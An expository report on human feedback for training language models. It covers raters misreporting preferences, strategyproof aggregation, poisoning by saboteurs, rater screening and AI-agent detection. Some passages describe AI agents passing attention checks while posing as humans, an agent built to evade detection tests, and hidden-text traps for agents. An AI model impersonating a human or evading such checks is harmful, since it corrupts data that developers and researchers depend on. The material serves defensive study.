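A rater who only compares answers can't give a 0, but she can lie about which one she prefers. In the earlier example about an argument with a sister, 60% of raters ranked the answers A (call tonight), B (write a letter), C (wait), and 40% ranked them B, C, A. B won because it had the highest average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that choosing a winner this way gives raters a reason to misreport. The larger group can make A win by pretending to prefer C to B.

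| Answer | Everyone is honest | Larger group ranks A, C, B | Smaller group also lies and ranks C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| B | **0.7** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.7** |

The lie leaves A's win rate unchanged but takes away B's wins over C. With the same settings as before, the odds go from about 21 to 1 for B over A to about 230 to 1 for A over B. The model also gives C, the answer the liars like least, about 6% of the time. A overtakes B once more than a third of the larger group lies.

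The smaller group can retaliate by pretending that C is its favourite, as in the last column. C then wins, although every rater truly prefers B to C. The smaller group gains because it prefers C to A. If the larger group expected this, it would do better to be honest, since A would then win. Whether lying helps a group therefore depends on what the other raters do.

Combining ratings by majority vote on each pair can remove the incentive to exaggerate. A then wins, so the larger group has no reason to lie and the smaller group can't change the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules of this kind because they are harder to manipulate. Raters can still gain by lying in other cases, because no reasonable voting rule prevents this in every election.

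### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage strategic raters can do and what it costs to stop them. They consider k raters who each judge a fixed set of comparisons. Rater i's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features:

r_i = θ_i1 × φ_1 + θ_i2 × φ_2 + …

Here φ_1, φ_2, … measure known features, such as detail or warmth, and the θs are how much rater i cares about each one. An honest rater chooses between answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that her true weights imply, while a strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across all raters, which economists call social welfare. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can increase her expected reward by using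 false weights, whatever the other raters do.

Methods that add up the raters' rewards are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Answer X scores 0.5 on both features, while answer Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. X's total reward is 1 and Y's is 0.75, so the model learns to give X. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her reported reward for X is 0. X's total then falls to 0.5, below Y's 0.75, so the model learns to give Y. Ann's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

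One rater can do far more damage than this. Suppose nine raters want answer X, which does nothing for the tenth. She gets a tiny benefit from answer Y, which happens to end with a proverb, a feature nobody cares about. If she pretends to care intensely about proverbs, Y can win, and the group loses almost all the welfare X would have provided. She can fake this intensity by always choosing the answer with a proverb, because a rater who does that seems to care more than one who chooses it 60% of the time.

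Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximizes a cautious estimate of the total reward. But in their example, the strategic rater can claim a preference as strong as those of the nine honest raters combined. If each of the nine felt as strongly as she pretends to, they would easily outweigh her.

### Why a strategyproof method can be so costly

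Making a method strategyproof can also be expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof turns training into an election:

1. Take any election with k voters and at least three candidates. Replace each voter with a rater and each candidate with a possible answer to one prompt.
2. Give each rater a reward of 1 for her first choice, just under 1 for her second and almost nothing for the rest, keeping them in her order of preference.
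3. Train the model on these raters, and elect the candidate whose answer it gives. If no rater can gain by lying, no voter can either.
4. Apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s. It proves that a voting rule under which lying never pays must either always follow one particular voter or allow only two possible winners.
5. Find a case in which each kind of rule does badly.

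Suppose there are ten raters and the method always picks Ann's favourite answer. She likes X best and Y second, while the other nine like Y best and X least. Y is worth almost 10 in total and X is worth 1, so the method achieves about a tenth of the possible welfare. A method that can only pick between two fixed answers can do even worse, because all ten raters might want some other answer.

Following a randomly chosen rater doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a randomly chosen rater would pick her own favourite, which is worth 1 in total.

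With ten raters, then, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 10% of the best possible welfare, and with 100 raters, no more than 1%. These are worst-case limits, and the usual loss may be smaller. If all ten raters want the same answer, for example, following any one of them loses no welfare.

### Using the median

The proof only works if raters can rank answers in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid its result by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature independently, so that its answers can have any level of warmth at any level of detail.

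Their remedy fits a set of weights to each rater's comparisons and calculates a range of plausible values around them. It takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Since the true weights could lie anywhere in their ranges, many medians are possible. It scores each policy by the least favourable of these medians and picks the policy with the best score.

Taking the median makes exaggeration useless. In the example with scores of 3, 6 and 6, the median is 6 whether the third rater reports her true 3 or a false 0. When features are independent, the best policy maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median weight matters. A rater who likes warmth therefore can't gain by pretending to dislike it. She may exaggerate how much she likes it, but this does no harm and can stop an estimation error from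 reversing the sign.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With limited data, estimation errors can let a rater gain by lying. Her maximum gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover every kind of policy that a lie might produce.

The method loses welfare for two reasons. It uses the median instead of the average, which causes an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. It also has to estimate the weights, which causes a second error. The upper bound on this second error grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. To double the number of raters without raising that bound, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each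 rater, or eight times as many in total.

These guarantees depend on assumptions that often don't hold for chatbots. Features can conflict, since an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. The median also has to be close to the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that this holds for a broad class of distributions when there are enough raters, but it fails when opinions are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80% of students weight information about the grants at −0.1, and the 20% who need it weight it at 1. The average is +0.12, but the median is −0.1 however many students take part, so the method would teach the model to leave out the grants. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method on a language model.

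*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method with a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Under this method, a group that cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer does best by naming that answer honestly. In general, an honest first choice doesn't rule out manipulation, since the larger group in the sister example put A first both when it was honest and when it lied.

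### When honest votes are the best strategy

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved a more encouraging result. Ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as raters become deterministic, meaning that each rater always picks the answer she prefers.

This depends on the assumption, also behind the random-rater result, that the finished model is given the same choices between two answers as the raters were, and equally often. The model then in effect gives each answer in proportion to its votes. A vote between B and C affects only how the model handles that choice, so a rater who votes for the answer she likes less makes her own outcome worse.

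The sister example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the larger group values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and the model only chooses between two of the three at a time. If everyone votes honestly, the group's members gain an average of 0.27 per choice compared with a coin flip. If they falsely rank C above B, they gain only 0.07. The same lie helped them earlier because the model was choosing among all three answers and nearly always gave the overall winner, so B's losses to C helped A. A chatbot also chooses among a vast number of possible answers, so it is closer to the earlier case.

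Raters whose honest choices vary can also gain influence by lying. A rater with a slight preference for A might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but she would have more influence if she chose it every time. This manipulation is mild because she still votes for the answer she prefers, and to the developer she would look like an unusually consistent rater.

Following votes in proportion also has a drawback, because it ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the possible welfare in the worst case. But the loss was limited in four datasets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. These datasets did not contain the extreme conflicts behind the worst case.

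### Charging raters for their influence

Charging raters for influence can also encourage honesty. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its preferences and size, and a provider trains the model to maximize the groups' total value, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers prove that without payments, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting.

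Their solution adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard tool from auction theory. Each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others:

charge = the others' best possible welfare without the group − the others' welfare with it

Suppose the provider can train version P or version Q, and there is no drift penalty. Hospital 1 values P at 10 and Q at 7. Hospital 2 values P at 0 and Q at 5. Q has the higher total value, 12 compared with 10, so the provider trains Q and charges Hospital 2 the 3 that Hospital 1 loses by not getting P. Hospital 2 still gains 2. If Q were worth only 2 to Hospital 2, it could still get Q by claiming 5, but it would pay 3 for something worth 2.

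Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated groups using Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group. Charges made honesty the best strategy in every case they tried.

In this scheme the groups pay the provider, but developers pay their raters, so a developer could deduct the charge from a fixed wage. The wage wouldn't change a rater's incentives, because it doesn't depend on what she reports. But raters whose views differ from everyone else's would tend to pay the most, because they change the result in a way that makes the others worse off. That could drive away the minority raters a representative pool needs.

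Calculating the charges also takes a lot of computation, because each one requires an extra training run to find out what the model would have been like without that group or rater. For the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, that would mean about 40 extra runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early or using versions saved during the main run, although the second shortcut loses the strict guarantee.

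*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that most work on incentives assumes professional raters under contract, and that contracts and gold questions (questions with known answers) are infeasible with anonymous users who click to give feedback. Even for professionals, pay tied to gold questions can't reward honesty about personal preferences, because preferences have no correct answers.

### Do raters know enough to manipulate the result?

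According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, raters are "strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". Few paid raters are likely to understand it, because a rater sees her own comparisons but usually not the other raters' choices or how the developer combines them. In the sister example, a member of the larger group would have to know that B was A's main rival. If the main rival were C, ranking C above B would help C, the answer she likes least.

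Research on other algorithms suggests that many of these attempts would fail. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports user studies in which people misjudged how much weight an algorithm gave to different features, and did worse as the algorithm became more complex. But it also cites Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off to influence surge pricing, so people can learn to manipulate an opaque system when their income depends on it. Conitzer and colleagues agree that not knowing how a system works may reduce manipulation, but warn that developers often can't guarantee this ignorance, just as they can't make a computer secure by keeping its design secret.

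A rater who does understand the system can have a noticeable effect if she supplies enough of the data. In the sister example, suppose a rater from the larger group supplied 4% of the data, like Anthropic's busiest early raters. If she falsely ranked C above B, the odds in favour of B over A would fall from about 21 to 1 to about 11 to 1. If she supplied only 0.1%, the odds would barely change.

Nobody appears to have measured real raters exaggerating to get their way. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, and existing datasets can't show whether it happens because a false comparison looks exactly like an honest one. Researchers could test for it by giving raters a stake in the finished model, explaining the aggregation rule to half of them, and checking whether that half answers differently.

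Most paid raters have little reason to care about the result, since they may never use the model. Members of a public panel with real authority over how a model discusses abortion, for example, would care about the outcome and so have a stronger incentive to exaggerate. The developer would probably also have to publish the aggregation rule to earn the public's trust. More democratic processes therefore need more protection from strategic raters.

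The people who assign work to raters can manipulate the result more easily than the raters can, because they see everyone's past ratings. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that whoever assigns the work can steer a model even if every rater is honest. Suppose Alice tends to call health answers unsafe and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health answers and Bob the political ones produces more "unsafe" ratings than the reverse, although both do the same amount of work.

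Liu and colleagues tested this with existing ratings of chatbot safety, choosing which person's rating to use for each item. In one test, the trained model flagged 63 percentage points more of the new answers as unsafe when they steered the assignments than when the assignments ignored past ratings. In three other tests the increase was 5 to 9 points, and at least one of these increases could be due to chance. With ratings of hazards in road videos, they could push the model's average score up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

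Strategyproof training doesn't help here, because nobody lies. In the video test, Liu and colleagues reduced the effect by setting some assignments in advance, using a rule that ignored people's past ratings.

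## Tests and checks for screening raters

Developers can screen raters before they start, while they work and after they hand in their ratings. Most of the methods come from opinion surveys and older labelling jobs that had correct answers, such as marking which photos contain a cat. Several of these methods work less well for RLHF, because two careful people can prefer different chatbot answers.

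### Identity checks, entry tests and training

Identity checks confirm that an account belongs to a real person who lives where they say they do and has no other account. These checks are needed because people trade accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

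Any cap on how much data one person may supply depends on identity checks, which also help a developer confirm that a pool has the intended mix of countries and ages. But a prejudiced, bored or hostile rater can pass them with her own passport, and they exclude honest people who lack the accepted documents. They also don't prove that the person who passed the check does the work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied or pasted text, though some may have been using a translation tool rather than a chatbot.

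Entry tests compare applicants' ratings of sample items with an answer key to catch people who misunderstand the task or can't read the language well enough. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a contractor gave applicants 50 questions about toxic comments, explained each mistake and required a score of at least 75%. The researchers wanted to compare how raters with different identities judge comments, so they kept ambiguous examples about those identities out of the test. OpenAI's agreement checks for InstructGPT, by contrast, included political material on which careful people disagree.

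A saboteur can pass an entry test by answering honestly, and a careless applicant may concentrate only until they pass. Prejudice is also hard to catch this way. The documentation for *FACET* (2023), a set of images for testing whether computer vision is fair, argues that consistently biased raters would probably have failed its training exam. But the exam would catch them only if it tested for their bias and whoever wrote the answer key didn't share it.

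*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) proposes screening raters with a general reasoning test. In the paper's experiment, high scorers repeated 92% of their judgments in a second round and low scorers repeated 45%. But the experiment had only ten participants, who marked a chatbot's answers to reasoning questions. The result mostly shows that people who are good at such questions can also mark them, so it doesn't justify excluding low scorers from rating tone or advice.

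Training explains the guidelines and lets raters practise. In *MultiProSE* (2025), a project to label Arabic texts for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, the researchers met with raters to discuss examples before the entry exam and, during the work, told them about their mistakes on items with known answers. Training and feedback help a well-meaning rater who has misunderstood "helpful", but not one who understands the instructions and ignores them.

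Training raters can suppress a minority view more thoroughly than excluding people would, because dissenters stay in the pool and give the developer's answer. That is fine if the raters' job is to extend the developer's judgment, but it defeats the purpose if they are supposed to represent a population. Readers of a published dataset often can't tell how much of this happened. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers and found that the papers often leave out how raters were trained, what they were paid and how well they agreed.

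### Gold questions

Once raters are at work, developers can hide gold questions, which have known answers, among the ordinary items. Such questions are hard to find for preference comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a preference comparison typically has no true label, since careful people may legitimately prefer different answers. Developers also can't trace a fault in the finished model back to one rater, because training mixes her data with everyone else's, and often with AI-generated data.

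Some comparisons are so lopsided that nearly every careful person would choose the same answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using these as gold questions, because a thoughtful choice looks just like a random click on a question that splits people evenly. Gold questions also have to resemble the ordinary items, or raters will notice them and take care only there.

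To find suitable comparisons, they use a reward model's prediction of which answer people will prefer:

certainty = |P(A preferred to B) − 1/2|

A comparison that the reward model puts at 98% to 2% scores 0.48, and one at 55% to 45% scores 0.05. The developer takes the highest-scoring comparisons and can have experts remove the bad ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with a public reward model on six datasets of human preferences. For most of the datasets, the model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about.

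The expert check is important because a reward model that has learned to favour long answers or standard English may give confident scores based on that bias. The gold questions would then penalize raters who don't share it.

They suggest a few tens to a hundred gold questions. With only ten two-option questions and a pass mark of eight, a rater who clicks at random has a 5% chance of passing, and a careful rater who gets each question right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 40, the random clicker's chance of passing falls to about 1 in 84,000 and the careful rater's chance of failing to about 1%. A larger set also makes it harder for raters to recognise the questions and share the answers.

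In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared realistic gold questions with obvious ones that told raters which option to select. Raters who got every check right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger with the realistic questions. This shows that realistic questions are better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones, but it doesn't show that they make raters work harder.

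Gold questions are good at catching carelessness. They miss a saboteur who misbehaves only on prompts containing a cue she has chosen, and they catch prejudice only if they happen to test for it. A rater with a good but unusual reason for disagreeing with the answer key may unfairly lose the job.

### Attention checks

Attention checks are simpler, because they test only whether someone is reading. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* describes two kinds. A trap question gives an instruction, such as "select the option 'strongly agree'". A speed bump asks a question that takes a moment's thought, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak. Who was weak?" These checks catch people who click without reading, but using too many will also exclude careful people who slip once. The checks may also make people deliberate more, which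 is a problem if the developer wants first impressions.

These checks assume that anyone who can follow the instruction is human. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to fill in surveys. According to the abstract, reprinted in District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It kept a consistent demographic persona, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the persona's education. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) adds that 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have flipped the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election.

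A rater who hands her work to such an agent will look more attentive than her colleagues, so passing an attention check no longer shows that a person did the work. The checks still catch people who skim.

### Repeated items

Developers can also show a rater the same comparison twice, some time apart, and see whether she makes the same choice. This needs no answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues favour it over having an expert recheck her work, and their model shows why. They assume that a rater judges a share η of items carefully and clicks at random on the rest. Then

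chance that she repeats her own choice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

chance that she matches the expert = 1/2 + ηc/2

Here δ measures how inconsistent careful raters are when they repeat a judgment, and c measures how strongly the raters and the expert favor the same answer. If careful raters repeat their choice 90% of the time, δ is 0.2. If both the raters and the expert would pick answer A 70% of the time, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16.

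With those values, a perfectly careful rater repeats her own choice 90% of the time but matches the expert only 58% of the time. Someone who clicks at random scores 50% on either test. The developer would need about 1,700 expert checks, or only about 40 repeated items, to tell a careful rater from one who clicks at random on half her items, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

The advantage shrinks if careful people are less consistent. If they normally repeat their answers 68% of the time, as in the small test described earlier, the developer would need about 300 repeated items instead of 40.

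The model also assumes that careless raters click at random, but many don't. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be consistent, as will a biased rater or a chatbot. Swapping the positions of the two answers at least exposes a rater who always clicks on the left. Raters with weak preferences are most at risk of unfair exclusion, because they may read both answers carefully and still choose differently the next day.

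### Agreement with other raters

If several people rate the same items, the developer can measure how often each rater agrees with the others. This check is meant to catch careless raters, but a low score can equally well come from a rater who holds a minority view.

Removing the raters who agree least with the others can eliminate a careful minority and keep people who click at random. Suppose that on questions about religion, 70 of 100 raters always prefer answer A, 20 always prefer B, and 10 click at random. Someone in the majority agrees with the other raters 75% of the time, a random clicker 50%, and a careful member of the minority only 24%. Removing the 20 lowest scorers would eliminate the whole minority and keep all 10 clickers, raising A's share of the votes from 75% to 94%. Removing the clickers instead would raise it to 78%.

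The problem is milder when raters also judge many items that all careful people agree on. If only 30% of the items divide the two groups, the clickers still score 50%, while the minority scores 74% and the majority 89%. Cutting the ten lowest-scoring raters then removes exactly the clickers, but cutting the lowest 30 still removes the entire minority as well.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this kind of filtering on real data. Among the 22 datasets they considered, they found two that still contained the spammers. In one, 123 people had judged whether chatbot conversations were harmful, and earlier quality checks had marked 19 of them as spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers had answered opinion questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. They tried three common filters: average agreement with other raters, and two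 more elaborate methods, MACE and CrowdTruth.

On the Mechanical Turk data, no filter classified people more accurately than calling everyone honest, which is right 81% of the time. On the chatbot data, two filters did slightly better than calling everyone honest, but only if they removed few people, ideally the lowest 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average rating away from the genuine raters' average and often reduced the variety of opinion.

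Most of the spammers rated much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so they were *less* random than honest raters. Someone who always gives the most common answer can score well on agreement, which helps explain why the filters missed such people and removed dissenters instead. The exact percentages may not carry over to preference data, because they come from only two datasets and the spam labels depend on other imperfect checks.

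*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) surveyed datasets on argument quality and found three whose creators had excluded raters for disagreeing with the others.

### Speed and signs of AI use

Timing records can reveal a rater who spends 20 seconds on a comparison that normally takes six minutes. They don't catch a rater who clicks immediately and then leaves the page open, and they can wrongly flag experts and fast readers.

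For detecting AI, researchers have started to replace attention checks with tests of *how* someone completes a task. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Including people whom they knew to be human let them discard tests that people often fail. Five tests worked well:

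- Typing records, which flag unnaturally fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, or suspicious pasting.
- A "reverse shibboleth", a question that AI can answer but people normally can't.
- Two hidden instructions in transparent text, which an AI agent reads and a person doesn't see.
- reCAPTCHA v3, which looks for non-human interaction with the page.

Together, the tests flagged every commercial agent that ran with simple instructions and 2.4% of the people. On seven survey platforms, the share of responses that failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

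An agent built with full knowledge of the tests evaded the four it tried to beat, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues find this reassuring. However, skilled raters earn far more than survey participants. The survey took people 8.2 minutes on average. Community Alignment's top rate of $90 an hour pays about $12 for that much work, so the same agent would make a profit.

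Researchers disagree about how common such agents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots, because they showed poor comprehension and chatbots did much better. The study used a detector made by Prolific, which also paid for the research. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the detector. The detector wrongly flagged none of 124 human responses, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 2%.

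Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the danger, and two of them have worked for or advised Prolific. The results of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues suggest that the choice of platform matters a great deal, at least for now, which supports neither extreme.

Other tests take less effort. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) asks people to find a value hidden in a moving image. Of 182 managers on Prolific, 181 succeeded, taking about 11 seconds on average. People with poor eyesight may fail the test. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends asking participants not to use AI. The evidence that this deters people was inconclusive, but it did deter at least some AI agents that operate a web browser. The study also recommends open-ended attention checks, because chatbots' answers to them often stand out.

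Much of this helps little when raters only click, because a choice copied from a chatbot leaves little trace. Developers could require a written reason for some choices, which would give them text to examine, but they would then have to be careful with raters who use dictation or translation software.

### Random audits

In an audit, an expert rechecks a random sample of ratings. Audits can catch almost any kind of bad rating because the expert can consider the whole item, but they are expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that for three of four real preference datasets, even the best possible test would need roughly 100 to 500 items per rater to measure carelessness reliably. If each rater completes 1,000 comparisons a week, that is roughly 10% to 50% of a week's work, and a company that can afford to have experts recheck that much could hire them to do the rating instead.

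Catching a saboteur is a different problem, because one blatant label may be enough to expose her. If she plants ten bad labels and the developer audits 5% of all labels at random, the chance of auditing at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

An expert who audits a planted label may not recognise it as bad. If the expert spots planted labels only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the ten falls to 22%. The developer would need to check about 21% of the data to have a 90% chance of auditing at least one of them.

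The chance that an audit includes a bad label rises quickly as the attack grows. With 45 bad labels, a 5% audit has a 90% chance of including at least one, and with 200 it is almost certain to. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, attacks on preference data usually needed hundreds of examples or more, so modest audits are an obstacle to attackers if experts can recognise the poisoned labels. Audits are much less useful against a strategic rater, whose false preferences look sincere. Auditors can also mistake their own opinions for the standard and exclude raters who disagree with them.

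### Removal with appeal

Most of the raters these checks flag may be innocent. Suppose 2% of 1,000 raters are malicious, and a test flags 95% of malicious raters and 5% of honest ones. No known test for malice is nearly this accurate. This hypothetical test would flag 19 of the 20 malicious raters and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 28% of the flagged raters would be malicious.

A second, equally accurate test of the 68 flagged raters would flag about 18 malicious raters and two or three honest ones, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But if many of the 49 honest raters failed because they hold an unusual view, another test with the same answer key will flag them again. It's better to have someone who wasn't involved in the first decision review the ratings and ask the rater to explain them. The developer can keep the rater's data out of training during the review.

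Appeals conflict with the secrecy that detection depends on. The internal document that Cox obtained instructs the people who review OpenAI's contractors, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because those who know the signs can hide them. But a contractor can hardly rebut evidence she hasn't seen. One compromise is to show her the ratings in question without revealing how the reviewers chose them. Appeals reduce wrongful exclusions, but they also make screening somewhat less secure, because a skilled saboteur may win reinstatement.

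The table sets each measure against the different kinds of bad rating. "Can worsen" means that the measure may make the pool less representative.

| Measure | Unrepresentative pool | Biased | Careless | Malicious | Strategic | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Help | No help | Stop banned raters returning | Stop multiple accounts | Stop multiple votes | People without accepted documents |
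| Entry tests | Can worsen | Help if items test the bias | Help a little | No help | No help | People who dispute the key |
| Training | Can worsen | Helps with misunderstandings | Helps a little | No help | No help | Nobody directly, but it can suppress views |
| Gold questions | Can worsen if answers are disputed | Help if items test the bias | Help | Help little | No help | People with unusual but good reasons |
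| Attention checks | No help | No help | Catch skimming, not AI use | No help | No help | Careful people who slip |
| Repeated items | No help | No help | Catch random clicking, not fixed habits | No help | No help | People with weak preferences |
| Agreement | Can worsen | Helps if few share the bias | Catches some random clicking | Helps if bad labels are frequent | Helps little | Dissenters |
| Timing and AI detection | No help | No help | Help | No help | No help | Fast readers, users of dictation or translation |
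| Random audits | Can worsen if auditors share one outlook | Help if auditors don't share the bias | Help, at high cost | Help against larger attacks | Help little | People who disagree with the auditor |
| Removal with appeal | Appeals can save dissenters | Depends on the check | Depends on the check | Depends on the check | Depends on the check | People who can't explain themselves well |

### Paying for quality

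Developers can use the same checks to decide pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who weighs the effort of judging carefully against the pay she expects, while the company sees only her results on n checked items. They compare two contracts. A bonus contract pays a base wage plus a fixed sum for passing, and a linear contract pays in proportion to her score. For each, they work out how far the company falls short of the ideal case in which it could observe her effort directly:

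- bonus contract: shortfall proportional to 1/√(n log n)
- linear contract: shortfall proportional to 1/n

Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 divides the shortfall by about 2.4 under a bonus contract and by four under a linear one. Provably, no contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

The bonus contract does worse because raters adjust their effort to it. A few dozen checks would separate good work from bad almost perfectly if a rater's effort were fixed. But as the test becomes more precise, she can safely cut her effort until she is only just above the pass mark. Under a linear contract, each bit of extra care earns her a little more.

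The results describe what happens as n grows, so they don't show which contract is cheaper with only a few checks. They also assume that the rater understands the contract and that a single number can measure the quality of her work. The Prolific experiment compared types of gold question, not types of contract, so the case for linear pay is theoretical.

Tying pay to a check also strengthens any bias the check has. A rater who is paid more for matching an expert has a reason to guess the expert's opinion when she disagrees with it. If her pay instead depends on repeating her own choices, she can easily get a perfect score by always picking the longer answer.

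Peer prediction scores raters without an answer key, by how well their answers correlate with other raters'. This differs from paying for agreement. A rater who always answers "A" may often agree with her peers, but her answers don't correlate with theirs because they don't vary with the items. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that honesty usually maximizes a rater's average score, which isn't enough if her pay depends on reaching a threshold score. When judgments have only two possible values, their method guarantees that honesty gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying would. No earlier method guaranteed this without strong assumptions. An honest dissenter may still earn less, because her answers correlate less with her peers'.

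### Can developers check quality without changing the values?

One way to address the conflict between quality and representation is to test raters only on items with a defensible answer. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* did this by leaving disputed examples out of its entry test. Realistic gold questions follow the same principle. If raters can't tell which items are tests, those who read the clear items carefully probably read the disputed ones carefully too.

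Even a fair test can change the mix of views if some groups pass more often, for example because they read English more easily. Hiring only the top scorers makes this worse. *MultiProSE* required a score above 70% and then hired the three highest scorers, which suits a small labelling project but would exaggerate any gap between groups in a large pool. A developer who wants a representative pool should set a modest pass mark, compare pass rates between groups and recruit replacements from the groups that lose the most people.

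The other main proposal is to judge raters by self-consistency, since a dissenter can be as consistent as anyone else. This test isn't neutral either. In an experiment for *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), people stated how likely they were to prefer one image to another, and also the reverse. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 1.1 on any of four pairs, which left 29 of the 60 raters. Those who remained had stronger preferences than the full group. The researchers recommend the filter because it made the results more coherent, but it also removed about half the raters for struggling with probability, which doesn't mean they lacked real preferences.

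Repeating only comparisons in which a rater called one response "much better" would avoid penalizing her for being undecided. A developer would still need gold questions to catch raters who are consistent because they follow a simple rule.

A statistical alternative is to estimate a separate answer for each group of raters, as *NUTMEG* (2025) does, so that a minority's shared view counts as signal rather than error. In its simulations, standard models made good raters look low-quality when they belonged to groups that disagreed. The method requires each rater's group membership, and it works poorly when only a few minority raters see an item. Its accuracy for the minority also fell by about 4% on average as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%.

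Developers who do filter by agreement should follow Fleisig and colleagues' advice to remove less than 5% of raters that way. They can also compare the ratings on disputed questions before and after filtering. In the example with 100 raters, a jump in support for answer A from 75% to 94% would be a clear reason to check which raters were removed.

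## Training on ratings of unequal reliability

Even careful screening excludes some honest raters and keeps some bad ones. A developer can instead keep everyone and use a training method that gives some raters' ratings more weight than others'. This avoids a cut-off, but it requires estimating each rater's reliability from preference data, which has no known correct answers to check ratings against.

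### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, which contain errors even when nobody knows the true answer. For a choice between two options, a simple version of their procedure runs as follows:

1. Guess the right answer to each item, usually by majority vote.
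2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by how often she matches the guesses.
3. Guess again, giving more accurate raters more weight, and record each guess as a probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

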